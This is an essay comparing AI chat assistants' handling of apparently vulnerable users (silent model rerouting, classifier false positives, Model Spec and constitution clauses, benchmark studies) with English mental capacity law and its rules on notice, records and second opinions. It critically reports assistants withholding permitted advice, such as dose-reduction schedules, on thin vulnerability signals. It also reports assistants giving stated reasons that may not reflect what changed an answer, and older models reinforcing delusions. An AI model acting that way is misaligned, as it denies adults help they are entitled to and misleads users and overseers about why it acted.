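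Many subscribers were unhappy when ChatGPT began switching models during conversations. Some had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, and found other models answering them. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a system that might switch models mid-chat when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the system worked message by message, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

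The Decoder pointed out that this was much wider than acute distress, and reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". A user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and argued that adults deserve to choose a model that suits their tolerance for risk.

OpenAI had announced the plan four weeks earlier, so calling the switch "secret" is not quite fair. But the announcement was made to the general public, and a person in the middle of a conversation learned of the switch only by asking. Turley compared the system to the existing practice of sending hard problems to reasoning models. That defence works if the second model is better at what the user wants, and people who had picked GPT-4o for its manner evidently did not think it was. The wider scope is harder to defend, because discussing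 an emotional topic such as a divorce or a parent's death is no evidence that someone is deciding badly.

In October 2025 OpenAI listed rerouting among the changes it had made. By August 2026 GPT-4o was no longer available in the ChatGPT app, so users could no longer make the choice that started the dispute. Turley's assurance that users can ask which model is active has also become less useful, because safety summaries can change an answer without changing the model.

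### How many people show these signs

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how common such conversations were.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
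| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million. On that figure, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The paper's own automated analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's because it counts conversations instead of people and uses a broader definition of vulnerability.

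Neither company interviewed anyone. OpenAI got its figures by applying its taxonomies to ChatGPT's traffic, and it called them an initial analysis that might change materially as its methods improved. The figures count people whose messages contained possible signs of a condition, whether or not they have it, and the categories overlap. OpenAI adds in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these rare conversations.

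"Some" may be an understatement. Call the share of users who really show the signs p, the share of those users whom a classifier catches r, and the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags f. The proportion of flags that are correct is then

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose p is OpenAI's 0.15%, and the classifier catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (both error rates are invented). Out of a million users, it would flag 1,350 correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its flags would be right. In England, a finding of incapacity has to be more likely right than wrong. To meet that standard while still catching 90%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 740 of the other users.

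Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the assistant does with the flag. It is plainly good enough for showing a crisis line, because a mistaken one takes up only a few seconds of the reader's time. If the same flag led the assistant to withhold advice on reducing a dose, about seven people would lose the advice for every one the restriction might protect, and some of the seven would stop taking their tablets anyway. OpenAI has not published the real error rates, and the prevalence figure depends on the same kind of detection, so nobody outside the company can calculate these numbers accurately.

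### What the developers' documents say about overriding an adult

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version listed three goals for deploying models, including preventing serious harm to users or others and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). A company can reasonably want to protect itself, but under the *Mental Capacity Act*, Mrs Kerr's surgeon could not count the hospital's reputation as part of her best interests.

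According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to work out what people intend.

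OpenAI's updated Model Spec addresses substituted judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, or suggest sleeping on an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for restraint, which is that if the company trained models to follow instructions only when those instructions served its own view of the good, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

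This is close to the English rule on unwise decisions. But the passages that Mowshowitz quotes contain no test of capacity and set no level of evidence at which a model may override an adult's choice. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in hard cases. The antidepressant question is a hard case because respect for her agency favours a full answer, while harm minimisation favours a cautious one. Neither value sets how sure the model must be about her state of mind before it puts caution first.

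Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 and used in training, comes closer to a rule. It says Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. When Claude declines to help, it should say so, though it need not always explain why, and it should not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. If models follow that last instruction reliably, it would remove much of the problem with partial answers. The preference for autonomy depends on whether the activity is legal and whom it endangers, not on the person's capacity, and the word "generally" leaves the exceptions to the model.

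When these systems judge a user vulnerable and restrict her, the judgment resembles a finding of incapacity in two ways. Another party's estimate of her state of mind changes what she can get, and much of the evidence is what she has said, often while asking for something else. Unlike a finding of incapacity, the judgment gives nobody the right to decide for her, and her doctor and bank can ignore it.

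The closest legal comparison is probably the interim order under section 48, which requires only "reason to believe". But a court follows an interim order with a proper ruling, whereas an assistant that restricts a user normally makes no further inquiry. A judgment that lasts for only one message does have the advantage of ending quickly, and H.L. could not count on a quick end to his confinement in the summer of 1997. Safety summaries reduce that advantage by carrying an earlier judgment forward.

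### How models treat users who seem vulnerable

The largest independent test so far found that newer models are much less likely to reinforce harmful thinking in a user in crisis. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants from about eight developers. The users showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with over 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

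The remaining failures often involved requests that looked like ordinary tasks. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested that the user was the subject, and a few helped with farewell notes. Transluce also found that, apart from showing banners with sources of help, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer interface. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from how companies train the models rather than from safeguards they add to the apps.

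Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that almost all the models in a benchmark from Mpathic also struggled with less obvious signs, and that their advice tended to get worse as conversations went on. Mpathic is a company that leading laboratories pay for advice on this problem. For the benchmark, psychologists held long conversations with the models, following scenarios written by clinicians.

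User satisfaction will not reveal these failures. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Some of those users later regretted what they had done, so liking an answer does not prove that it helped.

Researchers have studied excessive restriction less. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes a study that compared chatbots with a panel of clinicians. The chatbots' safeguards worked for the most dangerous questions, but their answers to other questions were inconsistent and did not closely match the clinicians' view of the risk. The researchers suspected that a single word such as "firearm" triggered some refusals. If so, a student writing an essay on gun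 deaths would get the same refusal as someone in danger. The clinicians were a small convenience sample, and the study used only single questions.

*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) shows how differently models can treat the same person. In the first message, an invented user says they felt like dying today and want help to keep going. In the second, they say people treat them as past their prime at thirty. The third asks for a luxury item that would impress people, a way to meet someone famous, or help with losing weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee ran each version 100 times on each of three models, for a total of 900 sessions, and coded whether the final reply kept the purchase, romance or treatment open as a solution.

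Claude 4.6 gave no shopping advice in any of its 300 sessions. It asked why the user spent time with people who made them feel ridiculous. GPT 5.4 gave shopping advice in 274 sessions and Grok 4.1 in 296, usually after telling the user that the purchase would not fix how they felt. Lee uses the term "adaptive capitulation" for cases where a model expresses sympathy, advises against an idea, and then helps with it in detail.

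The models did respond differently, but calling the helpful replies a failure assumes they were wrong, which needs to be shown. A thirty-year-old who has had a terrible day is still entitled to buy a handbag, and telling her that it won't make her happy before suggesting one is roughly what a tactful friend would do. The request for appetite suppressants is more worrying, because the drugs carry medical risks. The 900 sessions are also closer to nine tests, each repeated 100 times, because Lee used settings that minimise random variation. Every session began with a distressed user, so it is unclear whether Claude would have recommended a bag to someone cheerful. It may have held back because it judged the user vulnerable, or it may respond that way to anyone who hopes a bag will win them respect.

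Developers mostly test their assistants for too little caution. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version, and in 91% of difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, up from 77%. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test of whether the model produces disallowed content when a user may be delusional, psychotic or manic, which a model that refused every request would presumably pass.

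When OpenAI introduced safety summaries, it checked for side effects and found that users of everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and replies written without them. This is reassuring about the average user, but it provides little evidence about people whom a summary wrongly describes as suicidal, because they would be too few to affect an average.

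*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the problem is asking which users are vulnerable. Refusing sensitive requests from everybody takes help away from people who benefit from it, and may send them to less supervised systems. Special rules for listed groups, such as older people or those with a psychiatric diagnosis, restrict people who are managing well and miss others who have just lost a job or a spouse. In the UK Supreme Court's terms, those rules are a status approach. The paper proposes that assistants instead respond to a "vulnerability situation", which comprises the user's condition, the topic, how the relationship with the assistant is developing and the design of the product. Belonging to a group could raise the level of care without determining the response, and the system would never have to decide that the user is ill.

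The proposal is philosophical and includes no trial. It lists cognitive capacity as part of the user's condition but doesn't explain how a chat assistant could assess it. An assistant that shortens its answer about antidepressants because the situation looks risky has still made a judgment about the woman who asked. But under this scheme the judgment would lapse when her situation changed, so a bad week in March would not affect the answers she got in June.

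## Telling the person and recording the reasons

A woman who tells a chat assistant that she is sleeping badly probably does not expect the remark to count as evidence about her state of mind. In England and Wales, professionals who assess someone's capacity are supposed to tell the person that they are doing so and why. They should also record their reasoning so that someone else can follow it. These safeguards are among the easiest to carry out, but experienced professionals have neglected both.

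### Telling someone that an assessment is under way

The rule comes from *Wandsworth v M* (2017), which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherently problematic capacity thresholds the inherent jurisdiction and autonomy* quotes at length. J was about to turn 18. His mother had reportedly raised him and his brothers in extreme isolation, and he had spent nearly two years away from her in a residential unit. He now said he wanted to go home, but the professionals thought this would be a disaster. Late in the proceedings, the local authority produced an assessment concluding that J lacked capacity to decide where to live because of his "lack of insight" and "inflexibility of thought".

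One question on the assessment form was whether anyone had explained the assessment's purpose to J. The answer was "Yes", with a note that J knew his situation and that people had often discussed the topic with him. The judge, Hayden, heard the assessors' evidence and concluded that they had not explained the purpose. He held that nobody can properly assess a person's capacity without first telling them the assessment's purpose and extent. The omission was "probably fatal" to the finding and, at the least, gravely undermined it. Hayden connected this to the duty to take all practicable steps to help a person decide. A teenager who thinks he is having another chat with a social worker has no reason to make his best case for going home.

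J told his solicitor that at home he was free from being "homogenised by society", and that education was indoctrination. Hayden could not tell from the assessment whether such remarks showed incapacity or only unreasonableness.

J gained a fresh assessment, but he still did not go home. Hayden refused to find even "reason to believe" that J lacked capacity, then used a separate High Court power over vulnerable adults to bar him from living at his mother's home until someone assessed him properly. Mental Capacity Law and Policy thought this ethically right, but asked why Hayden had gone to such lengths to avoid an interim order only to produce almost the same result.

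Hayden returned to the point in *DP v Hillingdon* (2020). DP, a former computer programmer in his seventies, had lived in a care home for 16 years after two strokes and wanted to move to another, closer to his one friend outside the home. A doctor assessed him without explaining the visit or discussing the move. According to Bevan Brittan's *Case summary DP v London Borough of Hillingdon 2020 EWCOP 45* (2020), the doctor still concluded that DP could understand and retain the relevant information but could not weigh it or communicate a decision. Hayden called the failure to explain a "fundamental error" because it denied DP the chance to prepare and to show what he could do. Burrell's *Questions of Capacity* (2020) gives a social worker's account of watching the appeal.

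The appeal succeeded on a different ground, that the first judge had treated a question about capacity as one about best interests. DP had already waited nearly a year, and his case then had to start again before another judge.

The rule needs an exception for cases where the conversation is impossible, for example because the person cannot follow any explanation or a relative will not let the social worker in. Mental Capacity Law and Policy objected that a strict reading of the Wandsworth ruling would make it very difficult for courts to protect people whom others were keeping away from professionals. In DP's case Hayden accepted that, for interim purposes, a court may rely on all the available evidence, including hearsay, before any professional has assessed the person. This narrow exception would not excuse a doctor who met DP but did not explain the purpose of the visit.

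Telling people about an assessment is also different from asking their permission. Ruck Keene and colleagues advise that if someone refuses to take part, the assessor can still reach a conclusion from observation, care records and the views of people who know the person well. As of May 2026, the courts had not settled whether a person needs capacity to agree to being assessed.

### What the record should contain

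The *Mental Capacity Act* does not itself require most findings to be written down. Outside the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the requirement comes mainly from the rules for care providers and from guidance by the Care Quality Commission, which inspects them, as Ruck Keene and colleagues point out in *Calibrating capacity for care providers* (2024). They say a formal record is needed when there is a specific decision to make, a reasonable basis for doubting that the person can make it, and enough at stake to justify the paperwork. Choosing breakfast does not normally need a record, but ordering a takeaway might if the food is known to aggravate a serious illness. If a care home has no plans to use a door alarm, there is no decision to make about it, so the home does not need to assess whether a resident can agree to it.

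They also warn against filling in a form for every part of a care plan. Each form takes little time, but together the forms take staff away from residents and can make the few assessments that matter hard to find.

CASCAIDr's *North Bristol NHS Trust v R [2023] EWCOP 5* (2023) describes the case that set the minimum content for a record of a capacity assessment. R was a pregnant prisoner whose doctors thought a Caesarean section was the only safe course. They could not agree on whether she had capacity to decide about it, and it was hard even to establish whether she had an impairment of the mind or brain. The judge, MacDonald, accepted that a highly detailed written analysis would be too much to ask, given how many assessments professionals carry out every day. But he thought assessors must at least identify in writing the decision and the information relevant to it, and record how they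 conveyed that information and "with what result".

A record that covers the whole statutory test needs a little more. Mrs Kerr's surgeon could fit his on one page.

| Item | What he might write | What it lets a reader check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision | Whether to have the swollen artery repaired | That he did not assess her ability to decide things in general |
| The relevant information | It may burst and kill her; surgery has risks; she can leave it alone | Whether he expected her to know too much |
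| How he conveyed it | Said why he was asking; used plain words and a drawing | Whether she had a fair chance to follow |
| The support he tried | Came back at ten, when she is clearer, with her daughter there | Whether another time or helper might have changed the result |
| What she said | A burst artery would kill you, but this is the other lady's scan | Whether her words support his conclusion |
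| The ability that failed | Using the information, because she does not accept that the artery is hers | Whether he has merely recorded a disagreement |
| The cause | Dementia, in the psychiatrist's opinion | Whether fear or mistrust would explain it as well |

He could instead have written "dementia, no insight, lacks capacity". That might be correct, but neither Mrs Kerr nor a judge could tell.

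Reasons do not have to be long, even in court. *London Borough of Camden v BW & Anor (Capacity Decisions; Reasons)* (Lieven, 2026) concerned a 27-year-old autistic woman's capacity to decide whether to take an antipsychotic drug and whether her sister should receive information about her care, which she did not want. In written answers to questions from a psychiatrist, Dr Sheehan, BW said that she got angry and sometimes hit people without the drug, and that the drug had stopped her periods, which mattered to her. He concluded that she had capacity for both decisions. The trial judge, Hilder, disagreed in a few paragraphs. BW's supported accommodation provider had said that she would lose her placement if she assaulted staff again, and Dr Sheehan had never asked her about that.

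The London borough of Camden, which argued that BW had capacity, said on appeal that the presumption of capacity obliged Hilder to give particularly clear reasons. Lieven rejected this, holding that the standard is the same whatever the issue. Reasons must be clear enough for an informed reader to see why the judge reached the decision, and they can be brief because the parties already know the case.

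Hilder could see what the assessment had left out only because Dr Sheehan had recorded his questions. The Code of Practice warns against judging people's understanding before giving them the relevant information, and the assessment at the centre of the hearing had not raised the loss of her home with BW. Hilder had other evidence, including earlier assessments and accounts from BW's carers and sister. Still, asking BW one more question would have been a fairer way to find out whether she understood.

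### The evidence about AG

In *AMDC v AG & Anor* (Poole, 2020), an expert recorded a conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. AG was 68 and had frontal lobe dementia. She moved into a care home in July 2019 and later that year formed a relationship with another resident, CI, who used a wheelchair after a stroke that had not affected his mind. Staff found them in bed together. The couple wanted to marry and live together. A social worker assessed AG as unable to consent to sex, and in January 2020 the local authority took the case to the Court of Protection.

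The parties jointly instructed a forensic psychiatrist, Dr Quinn. He was experienced and conscientious, and visited AG three times during the first year of the pandemic. His opinions changed as follows.

| Report | Based on | Sexual relations | Marriage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2020 | A first interview | Lacks capacity | Not asked |
| June 2020 | A second interview | Has capacity, though it may fluctuate | Has capacity |
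| August 2020 | One new witness statement, with no interview | Probably impaired continuously | Not addressed |
| October 2020 | A third interview | Lacks capacity | Not revisited |

Dr Quinn's February report dealt with all the decisions in a single sentence. In their next letter, the lawyers asked him, with emphasis, to set out what information he had given AG about each decision and how she had handled it. They received his final report one working day before the hearing. In court he said that he stood by his June opinion on marriage because he had not looked at the question again, although he thought AG had deteriorated badly since then. On his evidence, AG had the capacity to marry CI but not to decide to have sex with him.

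On the second day the local authority conceded that it could not prove incapacity with this evidence. Poole said he had no misgivings about Dr Quinn's professionalism. His concerns were about what the reports lacked:

- enough evidence that AG had received the relevant information about each decision
- clear explanations of why the expert's opinion had changed
- a separate conclusion on each decision
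- an account of how the expert had tried to help AG take part in the last interview
- a convincing explanation of why the presumption of capacity no longer applied

In his last interview with AG, Dr Quinn "hit a brick wall": she gave empty answers and became irritable. Because he did not record what he had tried, nobody could tell whether she was unable to understand the interview, had too little help with it, or did not want to discuss her sex life with a psychiatrist.

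Poole then set out what would help a court in future. Experts should show that they have applied the Act's principles, and should explain any change of opinion. They need not transcribe the interview, but they should report anything the person said that they rely on. If the person will not engage, experts need not work through every question when doing so would be futile, but they should record what other approaches they tried.

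After the evidence collapsed, Poole decided that he could not simply dismiss the case, because the Court of Protection has to find out whether a person has capacity, not just settle a dispute between the parties. The evidence as a whole still gave him "reason to believe" that AG lacked capacity, so he made interim orders and adjourned until January. In the meantime, AG still could not leave the home, choose her care or have sex with CI.

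The second expert, Dr Mynors-Wallis, saw AG on 31 December 2020 for 90 minutes, including a cigarette break. At first she sighed and said she was fed up with people like him. He apologised several times for the personal questions he was about to ask, until she told him to get on with it. When he asked about pregnancy, she laughed and said she was too old, and that CI was just as likely to get pregnant. She knew about sexually transmitted infections and condoms, and she knew that she could refuse.

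Poole (2021), in *A v AG and CI (No. 2) (Rev 1)*, accepted the new report in full. AG had capacity to decide about sex and about contact with other people. She lacked capacity to conduct the litigation and to decide about where she lived, her care, her property and marriage. She did not consistently remember whether she was married, and believed a wedding would let her live independently and go back to work. The second expert had reached the opposite of Dr Quinn's final position on both sex and marriage.

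AG could probably have decided earlier in 2020, since her dementia was getting worse and she was found to have capacity at the end of December. That finding does not strictly prove she had it throughout the year, but Dr Quinn himself had thought in May that she could decide. Poole called it regrettable that the delay had kept the couple from intimacy. Martin and Kitzinger (2021), in *Capacity for sex and marriage*, thought regret was not enough for more than a year of supervision. The law on capacity for sex changed in June 2020, which required a further assessment, and court time was short, so they attribute only the last three months to the inadequate evidence.

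Martin and Kitzinger watched the October hearing and admit they came away thinking that AG almost certainly lacked capacity and that the judge was only being careful. The weak reports did not make them suspect the conclusion was wrong. A clearer account of the interviews might have made them suspect it, and would have given AG's lawyers something specific to challenge in February.

### Records outside the courtroom

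Most records never face that kind of questioning. At DP's appeal, Burrell heard the judge and lawyers say that the capacity assessments they see are often "poor", "inadequate" or "perfunctory". Some assessors had assessed capacity for the wrong decision, and others showed no sign of trying to help the person. Hayden said this was unsurprising because professionals have to complete so many assessments under pressure and on standard forms. Burrell, who was completing one or two formal assessments a week, left the hearing determined to insist on more visits when a case needed them.

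Court cases don't show how often assessments fail, because judges see disputed cases, which probably include a higher share of bad assessments than ordinary files do. But when nobody challenges a quiet resident's assessment, the record may be just as thin, and no lawyer will ever read it.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Reporting upon capacity for the court (and more broadly)* criticises many forms for being designed to record why a person lacks capacity, which presupposes the result before the assessment begins. The box on J's form had a different weakness, because an assessor could complete it by writing "Yes". Requiring the assessor to record the words used to explain the assessment, and the person's reply, would make that harder.

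Assessors may also write more carefully if they expect to defend what they write. In DP's case, Hayden suggested that the first judge could have put questions to the doctor or asked him to revisit his assessment, and doubted that a new expert was needed. 39 Essex Chambers thought the prospect of being questioned in court might "help concentrate minds".

### What a chat transcript leaves out

A chat assistant's transcripts are in one respect better than any hospital's notes. The transcript of the woman's conversation about antidepressants contains every word she and the assistant wrote. Poole did not ask experts for that much, but he did want them to connect the interview to the conclusion, and her transcript contains no such connection. It does not show that the assistant judged her to be at risk, or that another user would have received the schedule for reducing the dose. Someone reading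 it later might reasonably conclude that the model could not produce the schedule.

Most of the items in the surgeon's record have no counterpart for the assistant because it never carried out the steps. A truthful note would be very short: the user reported poor sleep and low motivation, and the assistant did not ask further and left out the dose schedule. Anyone who had to write that note might see that the assistant should have asked her one question before leaving the schedule out.

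Showing her the note would also give her notice. The assistant could tell her that it had left out how doctors reduce the dose because she had said nothing was worth the effort, and ask whether it had misunderstood her. She could then explain what she meant, or take the question to a pharmacist. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to tell her that it is declining, but not always to tell her why. Without the reason, she cannot correct a mistake the assistant has made about her.

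The rule that notice comes first is harder to apply to a chat assistant. A doctor's assessment has a beginning, so he can explain what he is doing before he starts. An assistant takes in every message as it arrives, including things the user mentions only in passing. She could easily forget a general warning given when she opened her account months earlier, so it is more useful to tell her when the assistant restricts something.

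One objection is that people can learn from an explanation what to leave out next time. This is a serious concern when the model is withholding a method of suicide, and a developer could then sensibly have it say that it is withholding something without identifying the remark that prompted it. The objection is much weaker for a dose schedule that a pharmacist would discuss at the counter. The courts have accepted a similar risk, because J and DP could also have used an explanation to prepare their answers, and Hayden counted DP's chance to prepare as a reason for giving one.

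### Whether a model's reasoning can serve as the record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the woman's question, this text might cover the poor sleep and the danger of an overdose, and end in favour of a cautious reply. It would look much like the missing record, with the advantage of being written before the decision rather than afterwards to defend it.

But the text may leave out whatever changed the answer, because models sometimes rely on cues that their written reasoning never mentions. Part of the cause may also lie outside the model. If a classifier blocked a fuller answer, the reasoning might not mention the block. A classifier usually produces a score, which is compared with a threshold, and the score alone explains no more than Dr Quinn's one-sentence conclusion did in February.

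Asking the assistant afterwards why it left something out is even less reliable. ChatGPT can name the active model because the system can look that up. When asked for reasons, however, it generates new text based on the conversation so far, and the explanation may be plausible without being true. The woman cannot question the assistant as Hayden questioned J's assessors, or compare its account with anyone else's.

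The developer, though, can test whether a remark affected the reply by rerunning the conversation with and without it, which is impossible with a human assessor. Suppose it reruns the user's conversation 100 times as she wrote it, and 100 times without the remark that nothing seems worth the effort. If the schedule is missing from 80 replies in the first set and 5 in the second (invented figures), the remark made most of the difference, whatever the model's reasoning mentioned. Dr Quinn could not have assessed AG again with no memory of her irritability. The test needs the same version of the model, the same settings and any stored notes about the user. The user could try a crude version in a new chat, but a safety summary from the earlier conversation might still affect the answer.

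Such a test identifies a cause, which is only part of a record's purpose. It does not show that the remark justified withholding the schedule. Courts do not require proof that an assessor's written reasons were the real ones. Hayden suspected that a determination to keep J in the unit had driven the assessment almost entirely. He did not have to decide whether this was true, because the written reasons were too weak to support the finding, whatever the motive.

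A model's stated reason could be useful in the same way even if it does not accurately describe what happened inside the model. If the assistant tells the woman that it withheld the schedule because she plans to overdose, and she has said nothing of the kind, she can point out the mistake. Developers can also check stated reasons across thousands of similar conversations. But a model trained to produce acceptable reasons might learn to do that without restricting people any more carefully, much as J's assessors had learned to write "Yes".

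For now, users can obtain little of this. The woman can keep her transcript, and some apps would show her the model's reasoning or, more often, a summary of it. She would not normally see a safety summary, a classifier's score or the threshold it crossed. In the UK and the EU, data protection law gives people a right to request the personal data a company holds about them, which probably covers a stored note describing someone as suicidal. The law does not require the company to supply a reason that its system never recorded.

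## Second opinions and independent assessors

A clear record lets someone else check a finding of incapacity, but most findings don't have to be checked. Mrs Kerr's surgeon asked a psychiatrist to see her because he thought it wise, though the *Mental Capacity Act* would have let him decide alone. In England and Wales, a second assessor is compulsory mainly when a hospital or care home wants to confine someone who cannot agree to it, or when psychiatrists want to detain a patient or keep treating a detained patient without consent.

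### Consulting a psychiatrist

The *Code of Practice* suggests bringing in a professional when a decision is complicated or has serious consequences, when the person disputes the finding, or when relatives and staff disagree about it. Mrs Kerr's operation was serious and she was indignant, so the surgeon had two good reasons to bring one in. But these are only suggestions, and a surgeon who went ahead alone would not automatically be breaking the law.

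The surgeon may not hand over the determination of capacity to the psychiatrist, whatever the psychiatrist advises. Suppose the psychiatrist sees Mrs Kerr on Tuesday and concludes that she cannot use the information. On Thursday Mrs Kerr tells the surgeon that she has been thinking, and supposes the artery must be hers after all. The psychiatrist's opinion may have been right on Tuesday, but the surgeon has heard from her since and can no longer rely on it.

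The surgeon also chooses which psychiatrist to ask, and could try another if he disliked the answer. In a compulsory second opinion, somebody else picks the assessor.

### Six assessments and a long queue

Under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, a hospital or care home that wants to confine someone applies to the local authority, which appoints assessors to answer six questions.

| Assessment | What the assessor asks |
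| --- | --- |
| Age | Is the person 18 or over? |
| No refusals | Would the confinement conflict with a valid advance decision, or with a decision by an attorney or deputy? |
| Mental capacity | Is the person unable to decide whether to stay there for care or treatment? |
| Mental health | Does the person have a mental disorder? |
| Eligibility | Should the hospital be using the Mental Health Act instead? |
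| Best interests | Is this a deprivation of liberty, and is it in the person's best interests, necessary and proportionate? |

At least two people must carry out the assessments. A doctor with experience of mental disorder does the mental health assessment, and a different professional, often a social worker, does the best interests assessment. The best interests assessor must not be involved in the person's care. If any of the six assessments goes against the application, the local authority cannot authorise the confinement.

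Demand has far outgrown this system. According to DHSC's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* (2026), the health department's annual count, local authorities completed 353,935 applications in the year to March 2025. Of these, 45% involved a full assessment and half closed with no assessment at all, in many cases probably because the person had died or moved. At the end of the year, 118,850 applications were still waiting, about four months' work. The average application took 126 days, although the limit for a standard one is 21.

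Fifty-eight per cent of the year's applications came with an urgent authorisation to cover the first week or two. If that runs out before an assessor comes, the person usually remains confined. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) describes patients and clinicians in this position as in "legal limbo", according to a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve.

The National Mental Capacity Forum's *Annual Report 2023-2025* quotes a parliamentary committee's 2018 remark that councils were left "having to work out how best to break the law". Parliament passed a replacement scheme in 2019, but governments repeatedly postponed it, and ministers then promised a new consultation for 2026.

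When assessors do complete a full assessment, they rarely stop a confinement, and 97.5% of fully assessed applications succeeded. The 3,975 that failed include cases where the person died or circumstances changed, so assessors rejected even fewer on the merits. The high success rate does not show that assessors approve applications uncritically. Many residents with advanced dementia plainly met the acid test that applied at the time, and assessors can also recommend conditions or a shorter authorisation, neither of which is counted in the refusal rate.

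The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 should shorten the queue, because many residents who seem content no longer count as detained. In its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, the government expects authorisations to fall significantly in the long term. ADASS (2026), which represents directors of adult social services, expects the safeguards eventually to cover a smaller group, mainly people who object. Later in June, ADASS told councils to keep responding to referrals in the meantime. Official figures do not yet show the effect. The latest release, DHSC's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England* (2026), came out in November but covers a year that ended two months before the ruling.

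Contented residents may lose less from the change in the law than it appears. In April, 39 Essex Chambers wrote that anyone not actively objecting was already "distinctly unlikely" to have their situation scrutinised. If the queue for assessment shortens, residents who are trying to leave should see an assessor sooner. But a resident whom staff wrongly believe to be content is worse off, because her case may never enter the queue.

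### Second opinion doctors

Under the Mental Health Act 1983, once three months have passed since a detained patient first received medication for a mental disorder, the hospital needs either the patient's consent or a certificate from a second opinion appointed doctor to continue it. This doctor is a consultant psychiatrist appointed by CQC. A significant change of treatment or a recommendation for electroconvulsive therapy can also require a visit from the doctor, who must consult a nurse and another professional who have been involved in the patient's treatment. The doctor may approve all, part or none of the plan.

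CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* reports 15,999 requests for these doctors, the most in five years. Where CQC recorded an outcome, the doctors left 79% of treatment plans unchanged, changed 17% slightly and 3% significantly, and issued no certificate for 2%. The unchanged share was 76% two years earlier, according to CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2022/23*.

One plan in five did not go through unchanged, which CQC takes as a sign of the service's importance. That is fair, but only 3% of cases, or about 330 patients a year, involved a significant change, and the figures don't show whether the change helped those patients. They also don't capture any effect on the first doctor, who may prescribe more carefully knowing that someone independent will review the dose.

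The percentages describe treatment plans, so they do not measure how often the visiting doctor thought that a patient recorded as unable to consent could in fact decide. Among requests for detained patients on medication, only 4% concerned someone recorded as capable and refusing. Perhaps nearly everyone for whom a request is made is too ill to decide. Or some hospitals may treat refusing the drug as evidence of incapacity, which a second doctor who looked mainly at the dose would not notice.

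Hospitals cancelled 27% of requests for a second opinion, most often because the patient had gone home. CQC points out that these patients may have spent their whole detention on treatment they did not or could not agree to, without an independent check. Detained patients who were Black or Black British waited 21 days on average, and White British patients 16. CQC cannot yet explain the gap. It anonymises requests before appointing a doctor, so doctors do not see a patient's ethnicity when they decide which cases to take.

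The Mental Health Act 2025 will give new protection to patients who have capacity and refuse treatment. According to Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*, the hospital will need both a "compelling reason" and a second doctor's certificate to override them. For medication, this will apply from the start of detention instead of after three months. The same protection will cover patients who now lack capacity but refused the drug in a valid advance decision.

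These provisions were not yet in force in mid-2026. The sections that took effect in February mostly concern conditional discharge and moving prisoners and other detainees to hospital. According to Hill Dickinson's *Mental Health Act updates in force from 6 April 2026* (2026), another section extended human rights duties to certain private providers. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gave no timetable for the rest. Mills & Reeve reports that CQC expects the whole Act to take about ten years to implement.

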